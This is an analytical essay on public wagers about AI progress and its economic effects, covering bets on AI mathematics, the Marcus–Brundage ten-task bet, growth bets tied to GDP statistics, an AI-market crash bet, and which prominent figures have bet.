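According to *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026), Litt still thought in January 2026 that models were working at about the level of a contest problem. Soon afterwards, in a test called First Proof, a group of mathematicians gave AI companies a week to prove ten lemmas, which are intermediate results on the way to a larger theorem. The lemmas came from papers the mathematicians had written but not released. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that OpenAI's model seemed to get five right and Google's six, and that together they solved as many as eight at least in part. The best public models had managed only two. Litt said the models did better than he had expected, although they had also produced thousands of pages of garbage.

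Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* quotes Litt's statement from that February, "I now expect to lose this bet." He added that he had misjudged even the models that already existed.

In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart, given the total number of points. It found a counterexample, much as the Manifold trader had imagined. Timothy Gowers, who has won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, said he would recommend the proof to *Annals* without hesitation, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026).

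OpenAI announced ten more results in August. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that the computing needed to find all ten solutions would cost customers about $2,000. Besiroglu's budget would pay for 500 attempts at that average of $200 each. OpenAI also failed to solve other major problems it tried, so the true cost per success is higher, but cost now seems unlikely to decide the bet.

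The AI also has to write the papers, and that part is less certain. People prepared the August manuscripts together with the model. In The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*, Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard mathematician who helped write a readable version of the May proof, says that the best models explain the easy parts of an argument at too much length and hurry through the hard ones. *Hurtling through 2026* suggested that AI could now get a paper into a top journal, and several people answered that it could not explain its research well enough to write the paper unaided.

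On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that users of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, had verified it. Litt had named this achievement, but with the condition that it be done "autonomously". By Alpöge's account, he combined two ideas in a simplified problem and steered the work to the right setting, and Claude far outpaced him near the end.

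Neither the Riemann proof nor the results of May and August meet the literal terms of the bet. An outsider would probably call them, taken together, an unclear case, and Litt has said he intends to decide unclear cases in Besiroglu's favor. He does not appear to have conceded publicly. In August he spoke to other mathematicians about a worst case, which he considers unlikely, in which human expertise in mathematics disappears. In the interview published in September he argued that models were still poor at building theories and choosing the right questions. He has until 2030, and waiting could settle his remaining doubt, which is whether AI can do this repeatedly and alone.

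### Ten tasks and a panel

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years. On 30 December, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* announced a bet between Marcus and Brundage on ten tasks. If AI systems can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If they can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

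Brundage breaks even at a 91% chance of winning (20,000 / 22,000). Marcus needs only a 9% chance, so his acceptance reveals very little about his beliefs, and the announcement includes a request that readers not infer them from the odds. The 91% figure does test Brundage's confidence. He had volunteered it, and he later forecast that AI would be "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027.

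The bet is a weaker test of their beliefs because, according to a footnote, both men promised to donate their own sums whoever wins. Charities will receive $22,000 in total either way, and the bet decides only who picks them. Suppose Brundage would have given the money away anyway, and thinks a dollar to Marcus's charity does half as much good as a dollar to his own. Losing then costs him the equivalent of $10,000, and winning gains him $1,000. The ratio is still 10:1 and the break-even probability still 91%, but he has much less to lose than $20,000. If he thought the two charities equally good, the money would give him no reason to care who won.

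Both men must accept the judges, who have broad discretion and can consult anyone and take months to decide. A task counts if an AI could do it with roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried. This stops Brundage from losing because, for example, no company wants to use AI to write obituaries, but it may also leave the judges to guess the result of an experiment that no one has run. The AI may be adapted somewhat to each task, but the bettors ruled out ten completely separate systems, and the judges must decide how general the successful ones are.

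| Task | What the judges must interpret | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and answer questions about it | Knowing when to laugh; making nothing up | Unclear |
| Read a new novel and answer questions about it | "Reliably" | Perhaps passed by the end of 2025 |
| Write short biographies and obituaries | *New York Times* quality, no obvious inventions | Unclear |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Mastering "the basics" | Partly shown |
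| Write persuasive legal briefs | No invented cases | Unclear |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | "Reliably"; joining up existing libraries does not count | Unclear |
| Write books, fiction and non-fiction | Pulitzer standard, little or no human involvement | Apparently not reached |
| Write screenplays | Oscar standard, little or no human involvement | Apparently not reached |
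| Make scientific discoveries | Paradigm-shifting, Nobel standard, little or no human involvement | Disputed |
| Convert published proofs into a form a computer can check | 20 papers out of 20 | Probably close |

Marcus predicted that no system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Taylor judged that he was right, but thought AI could perhaps do the task about novels.

For the film, the obituaries, the briefs and the code, the difficulty is reliability. A model that writes one excellent brief may invent a case in the next, and the terms don't set an acceptable error rate. Litt complained after First Proof that models overstated the published results they cited, a fault that would ruin a brief, but that was early in 2026 and newer models have since replaced them. The online shop Steam sells simple story games that their makers advertise as almost entirely the work of AI,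 although *Hurtling through 2026* suggests that people did more than write a single request.

The same post has better evidence about playing games. In May 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* after about 112,000 steps over several months, and in June Anthropic's Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about fifty hours. The models' training data could have included text about both games, so neither result shows that an AI can learn an unfamiliar game. In the card game *Slay the Spire*, agents with specialised software won six of ten attempts at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 attempts two levels higher. The bet requires only the basics, so the judges may give the six wins more weight than the 21 losses.

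Marcus seems safest on the tasks involving books and screenplays. *Hurtling through 2026* calls AI agents' writing poor as of August, and finds that they clearly could not yet make a text adventure as good as an admired existing one. A reader of the bet's announcement thought the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks went beyond AGI, towards superintelligence, and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal. Brundage needs at least one of those three, because, as somebody pointed out to Marcus on Astral Codex Ten, only seven tasks remain without them and he needs eight.

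His best chance of an eighth is the Riemann proof. It would be odd not to call it a Nobel-level achievement, though there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics and the judges would have to accept a proof as a scientific discovery. It is less clear whether Alpöge's part counts as "little or no human involvement". The bet's cost limit allows ten weeks of human work, and Alpöge and Claude took about a month, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, but the two bettors presumably meant that allowance for setting up the system.

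The judges must also decide whether the proof is "paradigm-shifting". Terence Tao said, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." But Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that other people soon cut the computer-checked version to 300,000 lines and that leading mathematicians were beginning to understand it. The panel will have months to decide, while Nobel committees often wait decades to see what a discovery leads to.

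Marcus had doubted the May result for similar reasons. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, he repeated the computer scientist Cal Newport's point that mathematicians had found the counterexample in a long transcript of the model's reasoning and rewritten it as a proof. Those objections are weaker against the Riemann result, which Claude helped put into computer-checked form.

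Litt also helped reword the tenth task in this bet, which originally covered "arbitrary" proofs from the literature. After he raised concerns, he and Ernest Davis, who had framed the task, agreed on a more exact version. The AI must convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics without a failure, and the papers may rely only on theorems already in the formal libraries or ones the AI can reach by reading a limited number of extra pages. The new wording is much easier to apply, and it excludes proofs that depend on long chains of unformalised work, which are among the hardest to convert. But because no failures are allowed, an AI that succeeds with 95% of such papers would pass only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). OpenAI's model converted all ten of its August results, which is encouraging for Brundage, although it had found those arguments itself.

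If the judges accept the Riemann proof but reject the books and screenplays, Brundage must win all seven of the other tasks. If each had an independent 95% chance, he would succeed 70% of the time, and to reach 91% he would need nearly 99% on each. His chances are better than this calculation implies because a more reliable model would do better at all the tasks. In January 2025 Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. His prospects now look considerably better, mainly because of mathematics, but still well below the 91% he needed at the odds he offered.

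## Bets on AI and economic growth

People who disagree about AI's effect on the economy can settle a bet with an official statistic instead of relying on a panel or one bettor's judgment. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares forecasts that economists and AI researchers have published since ChatGPT came out. The predicted boost to annual growth over the next decade ranges from 0.1% to 30%. By 2035, the highest and lowest forecasts differ by nearly a quadrillion dollars.

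At least four bets on this question have public terms. In each, the side that expects upheaval risks the smaller sum.

| Expects upheaval | Doubts it | Stakes | Break-even probability | What must happen | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew Barnett | Ted Sanders | $1,000 against $4,000 | 20% | World output or energy use in one year is 30% above its previous peak | 1 January 2043 |
| Matthew Barnett | Bryan Caplan | $500 against $2,000 | 20% | World output in one year is 30% above its previous peak | 1 January 2043 |
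| Holden Karnofsky | Bryan Caplan | $1,000 against $5,000 | 17% | World output reaches four times its 2024 level, or falls to half of it | End of 2044 |
| William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen | Benjamin Moll, Andrew Ho | $60,000 against $240,000 | 20% | US output per person is 15% above its peak of a year or more earlier | End of 2033 |

### Thirty per cent in a year

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% in one year. At an ordinary 3% a year, a rise of that size would take about nine years. The review puts the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century at about even. It warns against high confidence because the forecast applies economic models to conditions in which nobody has seen them work.

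Barnett used the 130% threshold in two bets in 2023, both at 4:1. In the first, with Ted Sanders, he also wins if world energy use jumps by 30%, which protects him if factories and data centres boom but the output statistics don't reflect it. Caplan (2023) describes that bet in *Explosive Growth Bet* and announces his own bet with Barnett, which has no energy condition.

Barnett argued that people can build computer chips much faster than they can raise children, and can copy software almost for free, so a workforce of AIs could grow very quickly and invent improvements to itself as it grew. Caplan thought Barnett was exaggerating AI's importance because he thought about it so much. Caplan argued that even a superb technology has to get past shortages, supply problems and above all regulators, who have strangled nuclear power for decades. He asked how world output could more than double in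 a year when builders wait a decade for permits. But the bet requires only a 30% rise, so Caplan seems to have argued against a harder condition than the one he signed.

A doubling of output does become relevant if regulators restrict AI in most countries and only one lets it be used freely. If that country produces a quarter of world output and the rest of the world grows by 3%, it would have to more than double its own output in a year to lift the world total by 30%. A reader suggested that countries that resisted AI would be outcompeted, but that could take more than a year.

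### The 2026 bet on American growth

On 14 August 2026, Benjamin Moll, an economist at the London School of Economics, proposed a growth bet on X. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, suggested terms the same day, and the two reached agreement the next day. Samuel Albanie, an AI researcher, and Tom Cohen joined MacAskill's side, and Andrew Ho joined Moll's. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out their agreement.

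The bet concerns real output per person in the United States, as published quarterly by the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the government agency that calculates GDP. MacAskill's side wins if output per person in any quarter through the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest quarterly figure from a year or more earlier. His side stakes $60,000 of the $300,000 total, so it breaks even at a 20% chance of winning.

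Moll added the rule about the peak to exclude recoveries from recessions. Suppose output per person falls from 100 to 90 and then climbs to 104 within a year. That is 15.6% growth from the bottom, enough to win an ordinary bet on annual growth, but output is only 4% above the old peak. Something like this happened in spring 2021, when real output was about 12% higher than a year earlier but only slightly higher than before the pandemic.

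MacAskill added a clause that only human beings count as population. If output rose by 30% and statisticians counted AI systems as people, adding 20% to the population, output per head would rise by only 8%. The clause keeps MacAskill from losing because the definition of population changed, just as Moll's clause keeps Moll from losing because of a rebound.

The BEA estimates each quarter's output three times, about one, two and three months after the quarter ends. If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for the third estimate. A release above 15.5% settles the bet at once, so MacAskill's side could win on a first estimate of 15.6% even if the BEA cut it to 14.9% two months later. If the BEA abandons the series or the result is unclear, a neutral adjudicator will decide, but the bettors have not yet chosen one.

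American output per person grew by about 2% a year over the twentieth century, according to Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, a debate about AI and growth. At that rate, a 15% rise takes seven years. MacAskill's side needs only half of Barnett's 30%, and in one country, but no quarter since the BEA's series began in 1947 would have met the condition. Total output rose by about 13% over 1950, when the country was recovering from a recession and rearming for the Korean War, but output per person rose by less, and by less still when measured from the previous peak.

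Even a very optimistic scenario might fall just short of the threshold. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030* describes three scenarios that Anthropic's economists published in 2026, none of which they presented as a prediction. In the extreme one, AI does nearly all knowledge work by itself and American GDP grows by 15% a year. But the bet is on output per person. If the population grew by half a percent a year, output per person would rise by 14.4%, and MacAskill's side would not win.

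### Reputation instead of escrow

The $240,000 is divided among three separate bets with the same odds and condition. MacAskill bets $10,000 against $40,000 from Moll, while Albanie and Cohen each bet $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho. Losers owe money only to their own opponents. Ho carries most of the risk on Moll's side. Because his two bets have the same condition, he will either win $50,000 or lose $200,000.

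Nobody holds the stakes, and under its terms the bet is an honour commitment backed by reputation. Escrow would have been expensive. Suppose Ho had locked up $200,000 until early 2034 in an account that only kept pace with inflation. If shares earn 5% a year after inflation, as Grilo assumed in his bet with Colbourn, Ho would have given up nearly $90,000 in returns to win at most $50,000. An escrow account invested in shares would avoid most of this cost, but somebody would have to run it. Relying on reputation is a reasonable choice for a bet at long odds with a distant deadline.

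The risk of nonpayment is greater for the people who expect fast growth, since they would win four times as much as they would lose. If Albanie thought there was only an 80% chance that Ho would pay, he would need a 24% chance of fast growth to break even, not 20%. Refusing to pay would hurt Moll's and MacAskill's public careers, and Ho has at least made his promise in public. A boom would probably also leave shareholders better able to pay.

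A boom would make the money less valuable to the winners, though. The amounts rise with consumer prices, which preserves what they can buy, but not what they are worth to someone who has become much richer. If a boom made a bettor twice as rich and an extra dollar half as valuable to him, his $4 of winnings would feel like $2. He would then need a 33% chance of winning to accept. The same assumption makes the bet more attractive to Ho, who would lose money only when he had plenty of it, and might accept even if he thought a boom 30% likely. The 20% in the terms may therefore be too low as a dividing line between the two sides' beliefs.

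Caplan and Barnett anticipated this problem. They set their stakes as amounts invested in the S&P 500 in July 2023 because, as Caplan put it, $2,000 would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett was right. If a boom doubled both Barnett's wealth and the value of the shares, the larger payment would make up for each dollar being worth less to him, and his break-even would return to 20%.

MacAskill's case is different because his winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or on preventing human extinction. That money could come too late, since by the time AI had raised American output by 15% in a year, a charity trying to make AI's arrival safer would have less left to influence.

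Alex Tabarrok reprinted the terms in *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (Marginal Revolution, 2026). He is known for calling a bet a tax on bullshit, but he thought neither side was bullshitting and their disagreement was real and important. He would side with Moll. Few other public reactions seem to have followed, and as of October 2026 neither side has reason to concede.

### What GDP can miss

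In Trammell, in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, the argument is that real GDP is a good guide to whether one country is richer than another, or one decade richer than an earlier one, but a poor guide to which of two technological futures would be better. Real consumption, which makes up most of GDP, grows at the average rate of all the goods people buy, weighted by how much they spend on each:

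*g* = *σ*₁ × *g*₁ + *σ*₂ × *g*₂ + …

Here *g* is the growth of the total, and each *σ* is the share of spending on the good whose quantity grows at the rate with the same subscript. A good that takes 20% of spending and grows by 1% therefore adds 0.2 percentage points to *g*.

Because total growth weights each good by its share of spending, it can stay low even when the output of AI-made goods soars. Suppose AI makes some goods so cheap that people spend only 5% of their money on them, and the quantity of everything else grows by 2%. For total growth to reach 15%, the quantity of AI-made goods would have to rise by more than 260% in a year. If people still spent 20% of their money on them, a 67% rise would be enough. So the more AI cuts the price of what it makes, the harder it may be for MacAskill to win, unless people buy so much more that the share of spending holds up.

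New goods are another problem. Trammell imagines an economy that produces only food until somebody invents string quartets. People are better off, but if the number of performances then grows no faster than the food supply, the invention does not raise measured growth, and if performances grow more slowly, the invention lowers it. Measured growth also depends on the order in which goods improve. If having plenty of one good leads people to spend a larger share of their money on another, measured growth is higher when the first good improves first, even though people end up with the same things. This especially affects bets on growth within one year, because their outcome depends on when each improvement arrives.

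In such cases the error favours the doubters. Moll and Ho could win their bets even if AI had made people far better off, and so could Sanders, unless the boom showed up in energy use. But Trammell thinks that once robots can build more robots, GDP could also explode without much gain in prosperity, because producing new robots counts as investment whether or not it ever raises living standards. That error would favour MacAskill's side.

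How much this matters depends on which claim the bet is supposed to test. If Moll and MacAskill disagree about GDP growth itself, the statistic is close to ideal. It is a weaker test of how capable AI will become, and weaker still of how much AI will change people's lives. In Anthropic's middle scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, yet GDP is only 8.3% higher than it would have been without AI. Moll could win easily in a world like that, even though most office workers would say that everything had changed.

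The bet is also narrower than the question of whether growth will ever become explosive. In the Asterisk debate, one participant gave a 65% chance of explosive growth once AI automates the vast majority of tasks, and the other, the economist Matt Clancy, gave 10–20%. Both could consistently take Moll's side of the bet if they expected AI to reach that level of automation after 2033.

### Caplan and Karnofsky

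Karnofsky and Caplan tried to avoid the gaps in official figures by leaving the measurement to a person. Caplan gives the terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. The announcement is undated but probably appeared in late 2024 or early 2025, since it starts from 2024 and Caplan calls the period to 2044 the next 20 years.

Karnofsky suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically but hasn't decided whether the change will be good or bad, so his bet with Caplan covers both. Caplan owes him $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, world output has plausibly reached four times its 2024 level or fallen to half of it. Otherwise Karnofsky owes Caplan $1,000. Karnofsky breaks even if the chance of either outcome is about 17% (1,000 / 6,000). Caplan expects AI to be like electricity or the internet, which took decades to have their full effect.

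To quadruple in 20 years, world output must grow by an average of about 7.2% a year. At 3% a year it would reach only 1.8 times its 2024 level. Karnofsky could still win after a long period of ordinary growth, for example if output grew by 3% a year until 2036 and by 15% a year from then until 2044. A single year of explosive growth would be enough for Barnett to win but would leave Karnofsky far short. Karnofsky believes that his side of the bet would have lost in every earlier 20-year period in history.

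A war unrelated to AI could halve world output and meet the collapse condition, which improves Karnofsky's chances of winning but makes the bet a weaker test of his views on AI. He is also less likely to collect after a collapse than after a boom, because the stakes are void if either man dies or becomes incapacitated, though backup adjudicators will still name a winner. Suppose Karnofsky thinks a boom and a collapse each have a 10% chance, but that there is only a 50% chance that both men would survive a collapse. He then has a 15% chance of winning $5,000 and an 80% chance of paying $1,000, so he loses $50 on average, even though the 20% chance he gives the two events is above his break-even point. He would collect nothing if a collapse left no survivors, but he did not ask Caplan to prepay, as Yudkowsky had.

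Caplan is the judge because the two men wanted to measure output "conceptually, as opposed to officially", and no agency publishes that figure. Karnofsky had in mind AI systems that build huge quantities of things in space for their own purposes, or for no purpose people can understand. Official statistics might omit these things, since no human would buy or sell them and perhaps no country would claim them. Caplan has promised to count them, but he would have to value them without market prices, so an honest judge could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

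Caplan has the final word on the outcome, even though he stands to lose five times as much as he could win. But the condition only has to be "plausible", which makes it harder for him to reject a borderline case, and he marked GPT-4's exam more generously than his opponent in that bet did. He wrote that he was humbled by Karnofsky's trust. Alex Tabarrok is the first of three people he has named to replace him if he can no longer judge. Once the result is clear, the loser has three months to pay and concede in public.

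### A bet on an AI crash

In *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds*, Remmelt (2025) offered the opposite kind of bet, that the AI market would crash within a year. He hoped for a crash and planned to give any winnings to organisers who could act quickly to restrict AI companies while they were weak. He had not yet defined a crash and asked readers how to do it. Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and forecaster, replied on 26 April 2025 that he would help turn the idea into a proper bet, and they had agreed on one by 8 May.

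Abramovitch would pay $25,000 if the market crashed by the end of 2026, and Remmelt would pay $5,000 if it did not. At least two of three things had to happen for Remmelt to win:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

Remmelt would break even on average if the chance of a crash was about 17%. He had earlier guessed that the chance of a crash that year was 40%, without defining a crash precisely, and lowered this to about 25% under the bet's written terms. Abramovitch thought the chance was about 4%. By their own estimates, Remmelt would gain $2,500 on average and Abramovitch $3,800.

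The terms did not fit what Remmelt expected to happen. He thought a crash was likely by 2029, not necessarily by 2026, and that it would most plausibly come from investors withdrawing their money while customers mostly kept their subscriptions. All three conditions were based on revenue, and such a withdrawal could have bankrupted a start-up without pushing its annual revenue below the threshold.

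A fall in revenue also takes time to show up in annual totals. OpenAI's revenue for 2025 was $13.1 billion, about eight times the threshold. In early 2026 the commenter Lee Bousfield calculated that OpenAI had probably earned another $3.3 billion in January and February, and Anthropic about $1.5 billion. Both companies had therefore passed their thresholds for both years, so a poor result from Nvidia alone could not win the bet. Bousfield wrote that Remmelt would lose even if a solar storm knocked out all electronics for the rest of the year. The bet had ten months left to run, but a crash that began in March 2026 could not have changed the result.

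Remmelt had already cut his estimate to about 1 in 8, which gave him an expected loss of $1,250. He praised Abramovitch for thinking the bet through and said he would stick to his commitment. Abramovitch agreed with Bousfield's calculation, having done the same one himself about a month earlier. He had asked Remmelt to pay and said he would happily make a similar bet again. As of October 2026, there seems to be no public record of whether Remmelt has paid. The agreed period runs to the end of December, so paying before then would be an early concession.

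The $5,000 is also weak evidence of how likely Remmelt thought a crash was. He regarded the bet partly as a hedge, since he expected money to do more for his cause after a crash. If each dollar would then be worth twice as much to him, he could reasonably have accepted the bet even if he thought he had only a 9% chance of winning. MacAskill's side would collect when money was plentiful, so its winnings would be worth less to it.

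## How often people in the AI risk debate have bet and paid

Nobody appears to have published a census of bets about AI, so it is hard to tell how unusual the uncertainty over Remmelt's $5,000 is. The LessWrong registry and the EA Forum's betting tag are both incomplete. Taylor's yearly collection of forecasts comes closest, though most of the forecasts involve no money. The 2025 edition quotes about 85, three of which have a stake: Besiroglu's bet with Litt, Druggan's bet on what Litt will say in 2030, and an offer by the programmer Victor Taelin. Two other people wrote that they "bet" something would happen, but meant only that they thought it likely.

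Taylor calls the collection a convenience sample, so three in 85 is a rough guide at best. Still, most of the people she quotes had publicly made a prediction with a date, and under the betting norm someone could have asked each of them to bet on it.

### The record of 25 people

The table starts from 25 names fixed in advance, because a list of known bettors cannot show how common betting is. Twelve of the 25 worry about AI, nine are sceptical of the danger or of short AI timelines, and four run AI companies. The first six rows cover worried people and the next six cover sceptics, although Barnett and Besiroglu have since bet on rapid progress. The fourth column gives the most each person could lose on a single bet about AI, based on the stakes originally agreed.

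| Person | Offers with no known taker | Opponents in agreed bets | Largest sum at risk | Bets decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | None known | Unknown, MixedNuts, Caplan, Christiano | $1,000 | Won one, with no money staked |
| Paul Christiano | Several to Yudkowsky, such as one on economic growth before 2045 | Yudkowsky | Nothing | Lost one, with no money staked |
| Holden Karnofsky | None known | Caplan | $1,000 | None |
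| William MacAskill | None known | Moll | $10,000 | None |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | None known | A LessWrong user, Basch, Kulveit | $1,100 | None |
| Greg Colbourn | Up to $250,000 | Grilo, Caplan | €20,000 | None |
| Robin Hanson | None known | Fox | $3,000 | None |
| Bryan Caplan | None known | Yudkowsky, Barnett (twice), Karnofsky, Colbourn | $5,000 | None |
| Gary Marcus | $500,000 to Musk, and a smaller bet to Alexander | Brundage | $2,000 | None |
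| Matthew Barnett | None known | Tomás B., Helm-Burger, Caplan (twice), Sanders | $1,000 | Lost two; one winner confirmed payment |
| Tamay Besiroglu | None known | Tomás B., Helm-Burger, Litt, Knoop | At least $500 | Lost two; one winner confirmed payment |
| Vasco Grilo | Up to $10,000 | Colbourn, Manheim | €10,000 | None |
| Elon Musk | None known | No public bet found | Nothing | None |
| Soares, Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Bostrom, Ord, LeCun, Andreessen, Narayanan, Altman, Amodei, Hassabis | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

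The last row includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who run OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. None of the twelve people in that row is a party to a bet in the LessWrong registry, the EA Forum's tag or Taylor's collection. But those lists miss many bets, and nobody seems to have searched each person's interviews and posts, so the blanks do not show that these people have never bet.

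At least 12 of the 25 have agreed to a public bet on AI, or 11 without Christiano's forecast, which had no money at stake. Choosing the names before counting the bets does not remove all the bias, since Colbourn, Barnett, Besiroglu and Grilo are prominent in this debate partly because they bet. Without them, the count is 8 of 21.

The betting also depends heavily on Caplan, who has bet against four of the other eleven bettors. Karnofsky's only known bet is with him. The bettors mostly read the same few blogs and forums, where an offer reaches someone who knows how such bets work and cares what other readers think. An academic or company head unfamiliar with the custom may not notice a challenge or see a reason to answer it.

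The heads of the companies still make bold forecasts. Taylor quotes Altman as saying in 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during the presidential term that ends in January 2029, and Amodei as saying that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. She judged Amodei's forecast false in the sense that mattered. Cowen would presumably say that their companies are their real bets. Running an AI company is a far larger commitment than anything in the table, but it can be profitable whether AGI arrives in 2028 or in 2038, so it is weak evidence of when they expect AGI.

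### Kokotajlo and the authors of *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI and now directs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI. In an earlier bet, a LessWrong user paid him $1,000 up front, and Kokotajlo will pay back $1,100, adjusted for inflation, if there is no AGI by the middle of 2030. Because the bet is about AGI rather than extinction, both men expect to be alive to settle it. The adjudicator, Ramana Kumar, decides whether there is convincing evidence that an AGI is operating. The suggested guidelines include solving hard mathematical problems unlike any in the system's training data and handling trick questions like those Gary Marcus asks. Kumar may change the list as people learn more about intelligence.

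At 2% interest, $1,000 grows to $1,100 in about five years. The loan seems to run for about seven, so Kokotajlo comes out ahead even if he is certain to lose, as Yudkowsky does with MixedNuts. His accepting the loan is therefore no evidence of his AI timelines. The lender could have done better with shares, which at 5% a year would have turned his $1,000 into about $1,400, but he may have wanted the disagreement on record.

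Kokotajlo's later bets are smaller but more informative. In April 2025 he and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. On the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, they offer $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing their minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for writing a good alternative scenario. They also invite anybody who disagrees with a forecast to bet.

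According to the AI Futures Project's round-up of reactions to its *AI 2027* scenario, many sceptics proposed bets, and the team had confirmed two at the time of writing. Diego Basch bet the team $100 at even odds that no AI will be a "superhuman coder" by the end of 2028, meaning a system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. Guillermo Rauch will judge. The team's rough median for that milestone was 2028, so even odds were fair by its own forecast and it could expect to gain almost nothing. A $100 bet on those terms is a weak sign of confidence.

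Jan Kulveit made a more unusual bet, that *AI 2027* would turn out less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 forecast by Kokotajlo that many readers thought had held up well. In April 2028 he pays $800 if he is wrong or receives $100 if he is right, so he needs an 89% chance of winning to break even, and the team needs only 11%. The writer of the round-up, though on the team's side, disagreed with Kokotajlo about the bet and thought the team was "basically giving money away to Jan", which implies a chance below 11% that the new scenario would match the old one. The judges will be some of Zvi Mowshowitz, Philip Tetlock, the researcher Daniel Eth and the three best AI systems at the time. The AI systems may have an interest in the verdict that nobody can measure, though the human judges can presumably overrule them.

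The team was still looking for more bets, but most proposals depended on whether AI would suddenly begin improving itself in 2027 or 2028, and ten such bets would provide little more information than one. The team therefore asked for conditional bets, which Hanson's futarchy also uses, such as bets on what would follow if that sudden improvement occurred. Such bets would let people who agree about timing bet on the consequences, but nobody seems to have announced one.

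### Offers without takers

The largest offers in the debate have gone unanswered. In May 2022 Musk told Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, that AGI would most likely exist by 2029. Gary Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 at even odds that it would not, with Musk winning if AI passed three of five tests by then. The tests covered films, novels, bug-free code, mathematical proofs and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and all but the cooking test later reappeared in Marcus's bet with Brundage. Other people added money, and in June Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) publicly raised the offer in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Musk does not appear to have replied.

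Even odds suited this claim much better than Scarborough's, because someone who thinks an event "most likely" should expect to profit at those odds. But $500,000 was too little to tempt Musk, who was worth about $200 billion. It was the same share of his wealth as 25 cents is for a person with $100,000. He also had little to lose by keeping quiet, since nobody expects him to answer every challenge.

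Marcus may have been lucky that Musk didn't take the bet. By late 2026 AI had perhaps passed the test on novels and was probably close to passing the one on proofs. With both, Musk would have needed one more to win, with three years left.

Musk later made the bolder forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and Marcus offered to bet him $1 million against it. Taylor judged the forecast mostly false, so Musk would probably have lost the bet if he had accepted. Musk had meanwhile predicted that digital superintelligence would arrive in 2025 or, if not then, in 2026 "for sure".

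Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company, HOC, would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems as well as he could in a proof assistant such as Lean. Taylor marked this prediction false too. Someone who had put his chance of success at 10% and bet the full sum against him at even odds would have expected to gain $80,000 (0.9 × 100,000 − 0.1 × 100,000). There seems to be no public record of anyone accepting.

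People pass up attractive bets for ordinary reasons. Few of those who saw Taelin's post would have had $100,000 to risk or any assurance that he would pay, and only Taelin could say exactly how competent he was. So the lack of takers does not show that his readers secretly believed him. Because nobody accepted, Taelin lost no money by making the offer, and he could go on to say that AGI in 2026 was more likely than not.

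An AI alignment researcher made a smaller offer in *A bet for Samo Burja*. Burja had said on a podcast that he would bet on AGI arriving in perhaps 20 to 50 years but not in the next five. The researcher offered $1,000 against Burja's $100 that it would arrive within five, with a Metaculus question to decide. The offer matched Burja's words well. He would have broken even with a 9% chance of being right, while the researcher needed 91%, which is an extreme forecast. The researcher ruled out a larger bet, having already given up three years of salary because of the same belief by leaving a well-paid industry job to work on AI safety. The lost salary is a real cost, but like Cowen's portfolios, it does not commit the researcher to a date or a probability. Burja does not seem to have replied publicly.

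After Colbourn agreed to bet with him, Grilo wrote in the comments on *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* (Grilo, 2025) that he had been messaging prominent people who worry about AI to suggest similar bets, with "no success so far". He didn't name them, so readers can't check how many he asked or what terms he offered.

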